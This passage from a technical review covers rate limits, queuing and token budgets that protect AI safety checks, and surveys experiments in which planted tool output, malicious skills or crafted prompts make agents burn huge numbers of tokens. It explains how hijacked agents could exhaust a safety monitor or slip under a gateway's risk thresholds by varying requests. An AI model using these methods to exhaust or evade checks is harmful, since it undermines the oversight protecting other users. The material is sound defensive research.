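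In the same work, however, each unit of payment an attacker sent along a chain of honest agents used up a unit of capacity at every honest step, up to 15 units in a chain of 16. Similarly, a hijacked agent that persuades other agents to make calls for it would use up their permits instead of its own. Charging child agents' calls to their parent does not prevent this, because the persuaded agents are not the hijacked agent's children. Capping the length of such chains would limit the loss.

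### Changing the queue instead of the limit

The condition above protects callers by keeping the queue short. An operator can also let a queue form and change who waits in it.

A concurrency cap limits how many calls an agent may have waiting or running. With a cap of one, the agent that built up 490 waiting calls could have only one check in the system, and the next caller would wait a fraction of a second instead of three minutes. If checks become slower, each agent's call rate falls in proportion, so nobody has to know the capacity in advance.

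A concurrency cap can also account for the size of each request. In Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, each request running on the server that manages a cluster of machines occupies one "seat", or several if the server expects it to return many objects. For a safety check, the length of the arguments would be an obvious basis for the estimate.

Fair queuing gives each client its own queue and next serves the client that has received the least service. Sheng and colleagues adapted it to language models by counting the tokens processed for each client, with output tokens weighted more heavily than input tokens. When a client returns after a quiet period, the method raises its count so that it can't save up unused service and claim it all at once. They proved that the service given to two clients with requests waiting can differ only by a fixed amount, which is at most twice the best achievable.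 Unlike a rate limit, the method leaves no capacity idle while any client has requests waiting.

Equal service over time does not guarantee a prompt answer, though. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) tests a steady client sharing a server with a very demanding one. With no fairness mechanism, the steady client waited about three and a half minutes for the first token of its answer. With Sheng and colleagues' method, it waited about 90 seconds. With the paper's own scheduler, which sets a deadline for every token and reserves some memory for clients that stay within their share, it waited 3.2 seconds. Only the first token matters here, because a safety check like Son's takes its verdict from a single prediction.

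Part of the remaining delay comes from features of shared graphics processors, such as one client's stored text pushing another's out of memory. Son's engine handles one check at a time, so fair queuing would be simpler there. The main delay left would be waiting for the check in progress, which could still take 20 seconds if an attacker had padded it.

A reserved share sets aside part of the model's time for trusted callers. The Kubernetes server gives each priority level a separate pool, and requests from one level can't use another's (Kubernetes, 2020). It exempts its own internal requests from all limits so that urgent work doesn't get stuck behind less urgent work it depends on. A reviewing model that opens files before deciding, like Cursor's, would need a similar exemption if its file reads went through the same queue. In Governed MCP, reserving 20% of capacity for the top trust tier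 would guarantee that tier one check every 1.8 seconds, whatever the other tiers did. Son says a priority queue would be straightforward to add, but the prototype doesn't have one.

The table shows how long an honest agent's next call would wait for its check to start if each check takes 358 ms. In both cases, each hostile agent has been sending 11 calls per second for a minute.

| Queue design | 1 hostile agent | 100 hostile agents |
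|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | about 3 minutes | about 6.5 hours, if the system can hold that many waiting calls |
| One outstanding call per agent | under 0.4 seconds | about 36 seconds |
| Fair queuing between agents | under 0.4 seconds | up to about 36 seconds |
| Reserved share, honest agent in the trusted group | under 0.4 seconds | under 0.4 seconds |

Like rate limits, concurrency caps and fair queuing lose much of their value against 100 agents because they divide access to the model by identity, and the attacker has most of the identities. Bali and colleagues' guarantee weakens in the same way, since it covers only clients that stay within an equal share, which is one check every 36 seconds with 101 agents. Grouping agents by the person or account responsible for them would restore the protection in all of these designs, if accounts are harder to create than agents.

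The reserved share does best in the table because the attacker there is outside the trusted group. But a hijacked agent keeps the trust tier it had before it read the planted instructions. If that was the top tier, its flood of calls goes into the reserved pool along with the most important work.

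## Tests of working limiters

The calculations above assume that a limiter counts correctly regardless of how many calls arrive or what the callers do. Developers of agent gateways have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with a script and a single caller. The test that came closest to an attack on a kernel cap was run on a network link.

### What counting costs

Son measured the token bucket in Governed MCP at 0.02 microseconds per call, averaged over 64 harmless calls that skipped the model check. A 358-millisecond safety check takes about 18 million times as long, so the limiter's overhead is no reason to leave it out.

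These measurements come from a nearly idle system. Each call through the gateway takes a lock, and Son found that the gateway took it 71 times over the whole session without any call having to wait. The gateway held the lock for 33 microseconds on average. That is far too short to cover a model check, so it must be a different lock from the one on the model, where a queue of agents would build up. Son's account of the tests doesn't mention the limiter refusing any calls.

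Rate limiting is slower when several machines have to share the counts. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested a gateway whose decisions depend on what each agent did recently. In one experiment, 500 agents sent 20 requests each, all at once. With the counts in its own memory, the gateway handled about 376,000 requests per second. With the counts in Redis, a database that many machines can share, it handled about 2,300, or 4,200 once Fernandez had grouped the database queries. Redis ran on the same computer, so a real network would slow it further. In a separate test with an artificial delay of 5 milliseconds per query, the gateway handled about 470 requests per second. That is still well over a hundred times what Son's model can check, so a shared cap looks fast enough.

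The in-memory version of Fernandez's limiter keeps a list of each agent's past requests and rereads it for every new one, so a flood from one agent slows the gateway down. Each request took 85 microseconds when one agent sent them all, and about 13 when 100 agents did. A token bucket avoids this slowdown because it stores only two numbers per caller, the permits left and the time of the last update.

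### A caller that does not adapt

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports the simplest test of a limit. AgentWall is an ordinary program on the developer's computer, outside the kernel, that sits between an agent and its tools. A script sent it 35 shell commands within 60 seconds, against a limit of 30. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and the session log recorded the same result.

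So the counter works for one caller that uses one tool and keeps calling it after a refusal. AgentWall limits each tool separately, and the test did not include a caller that switches tools or two agents calling at once. Aravind also warns that the protection weakens if an agent can act outside the program, which is the old problem of a check that does not always run.

The test also stayed within a single minute, and some limiters fail at the boundary between minutes. If a counter resets every 60 seconds, a caller can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that avoids this by counting the requests accepted in the preceding 60 seconds and allowing up to 240. The gateway applies the limit before any tool runs, but it keeps a separate count for each pair of access key and network address, so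 someone who used a stolen key from ten addresses would get 2,400 requests a minute. The specification recommends but does not require further limits per application and per customer.

### Callers that adapt

Fernandez's gateway is more elaborate than a rate limiter. It gives each request a risk score, and repetition raises the score:

- Reading public data starts at 0 and a money transfer involving a public resource at 35.
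- The gateway adds 15 points once an agent has made the same request three times in five minutes, and another 20 after more than ten in one minute.
- Three refusals within 24 hours add 15 points to everything the agent asks for.
- Scores up to 39 pass, scores from 40 to 69 go to a person, and the gateway refuses anything higher.
- After three refusals in ten minutes, it blocks the agent completely for five minutes.

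In the flooding experiment, one agent sent 500 identical transfers. The gateway approved two, sent eight to a person, refused three and blocked the other 487. A version with the same scores but no memory of earlier requests approved all 500. Fernandez gave every request the same timestamp, so no earlier request dropped out of the count. An agent that sent two transfers every five minutes would not trigger the repetition rules and could make 576 a day.

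Fernandez tested whether an agent could hide bad requests among good ones by sending 500 requests that alternated between high-risk transfers and harmless reads. The gateway blocked it after the fifth request, because approved requests do not cancel earlier refusals. Five workers sending the same request in parallel got no further than one worker, because a lock made the gateway handle the requests one at a time. Fernandez cautions that copies of the gateway using a replicated database could read different counts and reach different decisions.

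The agent avoided being refused or blocked by varying its requests slightly. When it sent the same sensitive transfer ten times, three requests went to a person, the gateway refused three, and the block caught four. When it changed the account name slightly each time, all ten went to a person. Each varied request scored 55, below the refusal threshold of 70. Fernandez lists keeping scores just under a limit as an attacker strategy called "threshold-hugging", and this test comes close to it.

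An earlier version of the gateway was harder to evade in this way, because its rule on requests per minute counted everything an agent did. But this also affected honest agents. Eleven harmless reads in a minute raised an unrelated transfer from 50 points to 70, so the gateway refused the transfer instead of sending it to a person. Fernandez removed these false refusals by counting each combination of operation and resource separately, which made it easier to evade the rule by varying requests. Son's separate bucket for each tool involves a milder form of the same tradeoff, because an agent can't invent new tools as easily as new account names.

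An attacker who knows the scoring formula has an easier option, which is to send requests that score 0. In another experiment, Fernandez sent 20 such requests, and the gateway approved them all. A separate monitor tracks the share of decisions that are not approvals. When requests like these gradually replaced the normal ones, that share fell from 70% to 57% and the monitor raised an alert. An honest workload would probably start with a much lower share, which would have little room to fall.

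The formula has a bigger gap against resource exhaustion. Reading public data starts at 0, and repetition adds at most 35 points for an agent with no recent refusals. The total stays under 39, so with the published weights the gateway approves the request no matter how often the agent repeats it. This makes sense for protecting bank accounts, but if every approved request triggered a safety check, the gateway would let a flood of harmless reads through to the model. A limiter that protects an AI component has to count every call toward the limit, including calls that look safe.

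### Many callers together

Fernandez also tested groups of agents. In one experiment, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents each sent ten high-risk requests. The gateway refused three from each agent and then blocked it, so the number of requests that got a full evaluation before the blocks took hold was three times the number of agents. (Fernandez describes these as requests that an attacker can execute, but the results record them as refused.)

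The collusion experiment used requests that started below the approval limit. Groups of one, two, three and five agents requested transfers on a shared account, with the repetition thresholds lowered to two so that the effect would appear quickly. Each agent got two requests approved, its third went to a person, and the gateway refused its fourth. A group of *N* agents therefore got 2*N* approvals. When the agents took turns, all 2*N* approvals came before the first refusal. When each agent finished before the next one started, the total was the same, but the first refusal came at the fourth request.

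Fernandez presents this as a safety result because cooperating agents get no more than the sum of their individual allowances. That is correct and rules out some worse outcomes, but it does little to protect a shared resource. The total has no ceiling unless something else limits the number of agents, as in the earlier calculation with *N* token buckets. The experiment also tested only a single burst. The repetition counts look back at most five minutes, so agents that stopped after two approvals could presumably get two more later.

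The growth is linear because the limiter was deliberately designed to keep agents' histories separate. Fernandez checked this separation and other properties with a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states of a simplified design, and found no violation in 4.3 billion states with two agents. The limiter therefore cannot detect agents acting as a group, even when it works as intended. Fernandez suggests adding a shared count for each resource, but expects it to cause some false refusals when many honest agents use the resource at once.

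### A flood against a kernel cap

Nair and Kurup (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, tested a cap in the Linux kernel against hostile traffic. The cap applied to a network link and involved no AI component. To serve agents' traffic quickly during congestion, their design has senders mark packets as agent traffic and routers serve marked packets first. Any program can add the mark, so a token bucket in the kernel caps the data rate of the whole marked class, and a classifier moves connections that do not behave like an agent's into a low-priority class.

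The main test used a 200-megabit-per-second link between two isolated network environments on one machine. The cap was 60 megabits per second, 1.5 times the honest agents' peak demand of 40. The test started 180 honest agent sessions within about 150 milliseconds, alongside human and bulk traffic. Twenty attacking sessions carried the agent mark but made large continuous transfers, each moving about 30 times as much data as an honest session. They raised total demand in the marked class to about 150 megabits per second, 2.5 times the cap. For most of the tests, Nair and Kurup left the classifier off to test the cap alone.

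They compared the design with two simpler ones. The first, Differentiated Services (DiffServ), is the ordinary priority scheme. They configured it to give bulk transfers low priority and put agents, people and attackers in one uncapped class. The second, the Linux scheduler fq_codel, ignores marks and gives each connection its own queue. The table shows the average delay in milliseconds during the flood, over five runs.

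| Scheme | Honest agents | Human traffic | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffServ | 0.62 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| fq_codel, tightest setting | 3.80 | 2.33 | 122 |
| Capped agent class, classifier off | 19.9 | 0.059 | 29 |
| Capped agent class, classifier on | 0.30 | 0.056 | 125 |

With the classifier off, the cap kept the delay of human traffic at one-eleventh of DiffServ's and close to its level without the flood (0.054 milliseconds). The difference of half a millisecond is too small for anyone to notice, but the result is evidence that the cap contains the flood. The cap also limited delay in a simulation with a heavier flood, at four times the cap. Human delay rose from 21 to 38 time steps without a cap, but only to 23 with one.

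The honest agents did much worse. The flood raised their delay from 0.11 to 19.9 milliseconds because they had to share 60 megabits per second with the attackers. They would have been better off under DiffServ or fq_codel, which had no special class for them.

The classifier solved this problem for crude attackers. It looked at four features of a connection's first eight data packets, such as its speed and how regularly the packets arrived. It demoted all 20 attackers in each of the five runs, typically 36 milliseconds after their first data packet, and none of the 900 honest sessions in the bursts. Nair and Kurup then added six attackers that copied an agent's message pattern, and the classifier missed all six in every run. After they retrained it on such imitators, it would have caught only a third of them.

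The six imitators did little damage, but six sessions were too few to fill the cap. With enough imitators, honest agents would presumably be back near 19.9 milliseconds. For synthetic traffic and attackers with a fixed strategy, the experiment supports the claim that a cap limits the harm to everyone outside the capped class even when detection fails. The classifier's perfect score against crude attackers is weaker evidence, because Nair and Kurup trained it on traffic from the same generator that produced the test traffic.

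In another simulation, an attacker opened many short connections that ended before the classifier could judge them. When new connections got full priority, these connections took 65 to 69% of the priority service. When all new connections shared a lane limited to a fifth of the cap, they took 7 to 14%. This supports the earlier suggestion that new agents should not each start with a full bucket.

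### Who pays for the cap

Nair and Kurup tried two ways to help the honest agents without the classifier. First, they raised the cap in steps from 60 to 180 megabits per second, which cut the honest agents' delay from 20.6 to 0.45 milliseconds and increased human delay from 0.07 to 0.19 milliseconds. This worked because the link also had room for the attackers' traffic. Raising Son's example limits would only lengthen the model's queue, because they already exceed what the model can check. Second, Nair and Kurup gave each connection its own queue inside the capped class, which cut the honest agents' delay from 20.6 to 11.4 milliseconds at the original cap.

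Unlike most limits on safety checks, the cap measures data rather than the number of connections. The attackers made up only a tenth of the sessions in the marked class but caused roughly three-quarters of its demand, so a cap on the number of sessions would have treated them like everyone else. The equivalent for a model is to require more permits for longer requests.

The remedy for attackers who create extra agents is to charge all of an account's agents to one shared limit. As with Nair and Kurup's capped class, though, one hijacked agent can use up the allowance while the account's honest agents wait. A separate queue for each agent within the account's limit would probably reduce the harm, as separate queues did on the network link, unless the attacker can start more agents in the account.

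## Attack experiments: high cost from few calls

A limit that counts only callers or calls does not account for how much work each one causes, as on Nair and Kurup's network link. That work varies especially widely with language models, which may write a hundred tokens for one request and fifty thousand for the next. In most of the experiments below, attackers used this variation to increase resource use while the agent's call rate stayed ordinary or fell.

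Most of these attackers were outsiders who fed bad data to an honest agent. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual assumptions, under which the attacker can change what the agent reads, including tool output, documents, database records and error messages, but can't change the budgets or bypass the gateway. The paper describes three methods: planting text that stays in the conversation, returning oversized tool output, and sending errors that provoke retries.

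The experiments mostly measured the agent's own model rather than a safety check. The results are still relevant to safety checks because some systems run the model and the check on the same hardware, and because a check has to process whatever call the agent writes.

### Very long tool calls

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls a tool server, the program that offers a tool to agents and returns its results. The attacker could edit only the text that the agent reads from the server, not the agent, the model or the user's question. The altered server led the agent to make several extra calls, each with a very long argument, and then returned the correct result.

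The tests covered six models from 2024 and 2025 (Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama, Qwen-3-32B, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air) on 464 questions from two standard collections. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, which generated 57,255 tokens per question under attack and 87 without it, a factor of 658. The smallest was a factor of about 66, on Seed-32B. The factors differ mostly because the models' normal output ranged from 87 to about 1,300 tokens per question, while under attack every model generated between 57,000 and 90,000.

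Users would have had little reason to complain about the answers. Llama-3.3 completed the task in 96.2% of attacked runs on one collection, compared with 98.1% without an attack. The other models' completion rates fell further, to 76% in the worst case.

The attack took about six tool calls per question, or nearly 10,000 tokens per call. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs about three minutes to write that many, so the agent would call its tool less often than usual. Any rate limit that allows normal use would therefore also allow the attack.

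The attack also slowed other users' work. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 questions at a time on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, alongside a fixed honest workload. The attack raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560 and increased the share of processor memory that held conversations in progress from under 1% to between 35% and 74%. The honest workload ran at about half its normal speed on average. In the worst case, with Qwen-3-32B, its speed fell from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738.

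Two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, checked the full record of each run and flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. They detect harmful content, and a long but harmless tool-call argument contains none. An AI component that judges tool calls would probably approve these calls for the same reason.

In Son's prototype, the same engine writes the agents' text and runs the safety checks, so the total time is easy to estimate. At 12.7 tokens per second, the engine would need about 75 minutes to write 57,255 tokens. The checks would take another 75 minutes to read them, at 78.6 milliseconds per token. In that time the agent would have used six permits, less than one second's worth of Son's example limit for web fetches. The estimate assumes that the engine has enough memory for such long arguments. If it doesn't, the result could be worse, because running out of that memory is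 one cause of a system-wide refusal in Son's gateway.

### The same idea in a working agent

Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with placeholder tool results and one tool per question. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with paid access to three commercial models (two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026). Here the attacker published a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that users install to give the agent a new ability. The table compares an ordinary request with one that ran the malicious skill at its most demanding setting.

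| Model | Ordinary request | Malicious skill | Increase in input tokens | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 16.4 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.1 times | No |

These increases are far below 658, for two reasons. The agents had a shell, so they could write a short script to produce the long text instead of writing it out. DeepSeek did this early on and Gemini partway through, and Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens. The baseline was also much larger. OpenClaw sends the model its instructions, tool descriptions and installed skills with every request, so even an ordinary request had 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens.

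Most of the remaining cost came from the extra steps, because the model reprocessed that whole context at each one. Dong and colleagues used different tasks for the ordinary and attacked requests, so the ratios compare the attack with typical use and do not isolate its effect exactly. The attack added at most 82 cents per request, so an attacker would need many victims, or one victim with many requests, to cause a serious loss.

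The call rate was again unremarkable. In one recorded run, Gemini made six extra calls to the malicious script over 56 extra seconds, about one every nine seconds. In another, DeepSeek made two in 24 seconds. The models reduced the damage by finding a shortcut, but a designer can't rely on them to do that. Dong and colleagues also tested a version of the skill that made it harder to reuse earlier text. In the recorded runs, this version consumed more input than the original, although DeepSeek adapted its script to it too.

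### Paying repeatedly for the same text

The model re-reads the conversation at each step, so any tool output in it costs money more than once. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls one tool that the agent already uses.

Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens. The first call to the model reads *P* tokens, the second reads *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and so on. Over *N* calls the model reads

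*N·P* + *T* · *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens.

If a tool returns 1,000 tokens on each of 20 calls, the second term, which counts re-read tokens, is 190,000, about ten times what the tool returned. With 40 calls it is 780,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the re-reading, even if the call rate stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions across six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Their headline figure is an amplification of 14,293, which is the total input in a session divided by the input to its first call. An honest session with several steps therefore also scores well above 1, and the median honest session scored between 24 and 55 in five of the six families. On Mistral Large, which produced the 14,293, the median was 24 for honest sessions and 4,337 for the simplest attack. If the first calls were of similar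 length, the attack raised consumption by a factor of about 180.

At the providers' list prices, attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Honest sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most, but the comparison includes only nine honest sessions.

The sessions averaged about six model calls. How long the agent kept going mattered more than the size of the planted text. On Llama-3.3, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two steps and consumed no more than honest runs. Versions that began with small, ordinary-looking results lasted longer and did more damage. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues held attacked and honest sessions to the same four tool calls, and the attacked sessions consumed only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the honest ones. This suggests that capping steps per task would contain the damage, but capping steps per second would not.

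One version of the attack was designed to stay under any size limit by increasing its output only while the agent kept calling. Its median session cost $0.08, compared with $1.29 for the simplest version, so an attacker who holds back to avoid detection loses much of the effect. But a rate limit would not force an attacker to hold back.

In a smaller test, discounts for stored text cut the total cost by 50% with one provider and by 1% with another. If a safety check reads the accumulated tool output along with each proposed call, each check is also longer than the one before it.

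### Long answers and hidden reasoning

An attacker may not need extra tool calls. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and providers often hide this text from the user but charge for it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated problems in material that an application retrieves, such as a web page. The attacker did not control the model or the user's question. The model worked on the planted problems as well as the question, and still answered the question correctly.

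Hidden reasoning rose by factors of 13 and 46 on two sets of factual questions and by a factor of 12 on a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Kumar and colleagues also planted material in code repositories and skills for three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. The abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times, and the introduction gives 12.7 times for poisoned skill files. Planted images raised reasoning by at most 2.7 times.

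Problems that are hard for people don't necessarily make a model use more reasoning tokens. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took an average of about 8,900 reasoning tokens across OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, less than half as many as a simple puzzle took. A filter for difficult questions would therefore miss some of those that use the most tokens. Newer models don't seem to be safer, since Kumar and colleagues found that these models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier generations.

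In the question-answering tests, the attack changes only the web page included in the victim application's request to the model, so a limit on the number of calls cannot distinguish the attack from a normal request. The user may not notice either, because many applications charge a flat subscription and the company that runs the application pays for the tokens.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more direct attacker, an ordinary customer who can send prompts to a model service and read the answers. An automated search found 20-token prompts that provoked extremely long answers, and each search cost at most about 44 cents. The attack worked on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI GPT model and DeepSeek R1, though prompts tuned for one model usually failed on unrelated ones.

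On the commercial services, Li and colleagues measured only the length of the answers. They tested the effect on availability on their own servers, one of which had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and ran an 8-billion-parameter model. They sent it ten requests per minute, which they describe as within the limits that services commonly set. Anthropic's Start tier, from the first section, allows 400 times as many. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Throughput fell to as low as 1% of normal in their tests.

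The condition for safe limits from the calculations explains this result. It requires that calls add less than one minute of work per minute, but each prompt caused around four minutes of computation, so ten prompts per minute added about 40. The server was small, so this does not show that ten requests a minute would overload a large commercial service. A single machine that runs its own safety model is closer to the test server than to such a service.

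A cap on the length of answers helped only when it was very tight. The server did about as badly with a 1,024-token cap as with no cap, still slowed down at 256, and stayed stable at 128. Li and colleagues call the 128-token cap unrealistic because users of a general service often need longer answers, but a safety check often doesn't need them. Son's check and the short-answering one in *SAFETY SENTRY* would fit easily within 128 tokens, though StepGuard's would not. A cap on answers also doesn't reduce the work of reading a long request.

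Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can make a safety check very slow. If the check then exceeds its time limit, either the action goes ahead unreviewed or the work is blocked.

### Loops and fan-out

Some attacks do raise the number of calls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which planted instructions drove agents into endless loops with a success rate above 80%. In the paper's own live tests, agents with access to email, a chat service and files were prone to conversational loops that used up resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

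Zhang and colleagues cite two further results. Tools that referred the agent from one to another in a circle raised token use by up to 142 times. The AgentDoS project searched 20 open-source agents for flaws that let an attacker exhaust resources and found 36 such flaws in 16 of the agents.

A loop usually adds calls slowly, because after each error the agent's model has to read the message, write another call and wait for the tool. If the tool is a shell command that takes four to six seconds, as in Zheng and colleagues' measurements, the loop makes at most 10 to 15 calls a minute. Neither AgentWall's limit of 30 calls a minute nor Son's limit of one shell command per second would refuse any of them. A background process can repeat a call without waiting for a model, so a rate limit would slow it down, provided its calls go through the gateway.

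A related problem is fan-out, where one result gives the agent many new things to look up. The security company Forcepoint simulated it in September 2026. According to SC Media, a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept returning long lists of related topics, and the agent followed them as instructed. Without safeguards, it made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow a chain of topics, and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when it detected excessive fan-out. It made one call at a cost of two cents.

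The contrast is only limited evidence for the safeguards. The $10 is the product of a 500-call cap and a price of two cents per call, both of which Forcepoint chose for the demonstration. Forcepoint's researcher Jyotika Singh said that without the cap the cost could be orders of magnitude higher. The three safeguards also ran together, so the result does not show which one mattered. SC Media does not describe a test with an honest source, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would also stop a research agent after one lookup on an ordinary task, which would make it useless. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in real use.

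Whether a rate limit would catch fan-out depends on how fast the calls come. An agent that sent all 500 lookups at once would soon use up its permits. But in Forcepoint's example of a real attack, the agent follows fake links for an hour. Spread over an hour, 500 calls come to one every 7.2 seconds, which is just within the strict limit from the calculations of about one call every 7 seconds for each of 20 agents.

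The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, describes this gap in its 2026 list for language-model applications. It calls the general problem "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application lacks proper controls on its resource use, and moved it from tenth place in 2025 to sixth. In OWASP's example, a step in a conversation costs about $0.001 at the start and about $0.50 by the hundredth step, because the context keeps growing. No single request exceeds a limit, yet the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. If the cost rises steadily, one such session costs about $25, and a dozen cost about $300.

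Unbounded consumption also includes attacks that a rate limit handles well because they depend on a high volume of requests. SC Media mentions one in which an attacker uses a stolen access key to flood a paid service with requests.

The table groups the attacks by what they increase. "Call-rate limit" here means a cap on calls per second or minute that is high enough to allow normal work.

| Attack | What it inflates | Visible to a call-rate limit? |
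|---|---|---|
| Tool server that provokes very long calls | Text the model writes, memory, energy, and the length of any safety check | No. About six calls per question, probably minutes apart |
| Malicious skill in a working agent | Text the model re-reads | No. Two to six extra tool calls in under a minute |
| Planted tool output that stays in the conversation | Text the model re-reads, roughly with the square of the number of steps | No |
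| Unrelated problems in retrieved material | Hidden reasoning | No. The question-answering attack needs no extra calls |
| Short prompts that provoke very long answers | Text the model writes, server memory | No, at ten requests a minute |
| Retry loops | Number of calls, and text the model re-reads | Usually not, because each call waits for the model and the tool |
| Fan-out from a poisoned source | Number of calls | Only if the agent sends the calls close together |
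| High volume through a stolen key | Number of calls | Yes |

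## Defence experiments: limits on total work

A trusted component outside the agent can limit a task's total work, rather than its number of calls, by giving it a fixed token budget. The component counts the input and output tokens of the task's model calls and stops the task when the budget runs out. Very long tool calls, re-read conversations and needless reasoning all count towards the budget.

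The difficulty is that nobody knows how many tokens a call will take until the model has finished writing.

### Reserving before each call

Suppose a task has a budget of 50,000 tokens and has used 30,000. Its next call will read 8,000 tokens and may write up to 16,000. The simplest check compares 30,000 with 50,000, lets the call run and adds its usage afterwards. If planted text makes the model write the full 16,000, the total reaches 54,000. If the agent sends three such calls at once, all three pass the check because none of their usage has been added yet, and the total can reach 102,000.

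A gateway can instead reserve the worst case, 24,000 tokens, before it sends the call. Since 30,000 + 24,000 is more than 50,000, it refuses. When a call does run, the gateway charges the actual usage afterwards and returns the rest of the reservation, a step known as settlement. With a budget *B*, tokens already spent *S* and outstanding reservations *P*, a call with worst case *q* may start only if

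*S* + *P* + *q* ≤ *B*.

The total then can't exceed *B*, because no call starts unless its worst case fits. This wastes some budget, since the refused call might have written only 200 tokens and left the task at 38,200.

The overshoot happens in practice. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's usage between actions. In one of 50 trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 tokens by the time the monitor stopped it.

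In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Five existing setups exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and Khan's library, which reserves money before each call, never did. Three of the five capped the number of steps instead of the money, so their failure is unsurprising. The other two tracked the money but checked it after each call. These runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, but 160 more runs at four randomness settings also stayed under the cap. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did just as well as the library on a single agent, so the benefit came from the reservation.

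Khan also tested three workers that shared a cap of 60 units, with each call using 23. When the workers checked the total before calling and recorded their usage afterwards, all three ran and used 69 units in total, in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one worker ran, although two would have used 46 units and stayed within the cap.

Khan's default method wastes budget because its cautious estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with a real agent framework and a five-cent cap, it served 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent.

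A reservation also requires a true upper limit on what a call can use, and some reasoning models don't have one. Khan notes that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output cap does not limit, and recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main protection for these models. Attackers can also use planted problems to push these models into long reasoning.

Lost replies cause another kind of overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a budget of two paid calls, split between workers A and B. Both send their calls, but A's reply is lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and refunds its unit. B spends the refund, and then A's original call completes, so three calls have run on a budget of two. The paper proposes keeping an uncertain call charged until there is proof of what happened.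 *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise charges the maximum when a call's outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. However, charging for uncertain calls lets an attacker who can make replies disappear tie up the budget without using it.

### How Bounded Autonomy works

Chen and colleagues combined reservation with several other controls and tested the combination against attacks. Their system runs each task from a trusted service called the host, which includes a gateway that handles every model and tool call and holds the credentials for them. None of this runs in the kernel, though a kernel that could recognise individual model requests could do the same accounting.

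Before a task starts, the host loads a fixed graph of the task's steps. A refund, for example, might consist of finding the order, checking that it qualifies and issuing the payment. Each step has its own allowed tools, budget and completion condition. The host checks that condition against the business's records, so a tool result containing the word "completed" doesn't end the step. The agent can plan as it likes within a step, but it can't add steps, so it can't create new budgets. Between steps, the host replaces the conversation with a short summary that it builds by fixed rules, so planted text doesn't stay in the conversation for the whole task.

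Chen and colleagues set the budgets using harmless training runs. For each step, they calculated the smallest budget that would have let the whole run through, including room for each reservation. They took the 95th percentile of the tasks' most demanding steps, adjusted it by testing on held-out tasks, and added 2%. A step whose first request alone needs more than this gets a larger budget. Each step receives its budget only once, even after retries, restarts or a change of agent name.

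Before sending a model call, the gateway reserves tokens for the exact length of the request plus the longest permitted answer, which is about 16,000 tokens for one of the tested models and 32,000 for the other. After the call, it replaces the reservation with the actual usage and only then releases the result to the agent. If it can't establish what the call consumed, the reservation stays in place. Separate limits cap a task at 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

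The last part is a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the task's total tokens. When a step runs out of budget or keeps repeating without progress, the host freezes it and may try again from the last verified state, leaving out the suspect material. All retries in a task draw on the same pool, which is never refilled, with at most three attempts. If each interruption brought a new budget, an attacker could get more tokens by causing interruptions.

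The ceiling depends on a gateway that nobody can bypass, a model provider that enforces the cap on answers and reports usage honestly, and an operator who knows the tasks in advance and has trustworthy records to check them against. If a bill exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the task, but the excess is already spent. The ceiling should also hold against a hijacked agent, since the gateway has the credentials, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

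### What the defence saved

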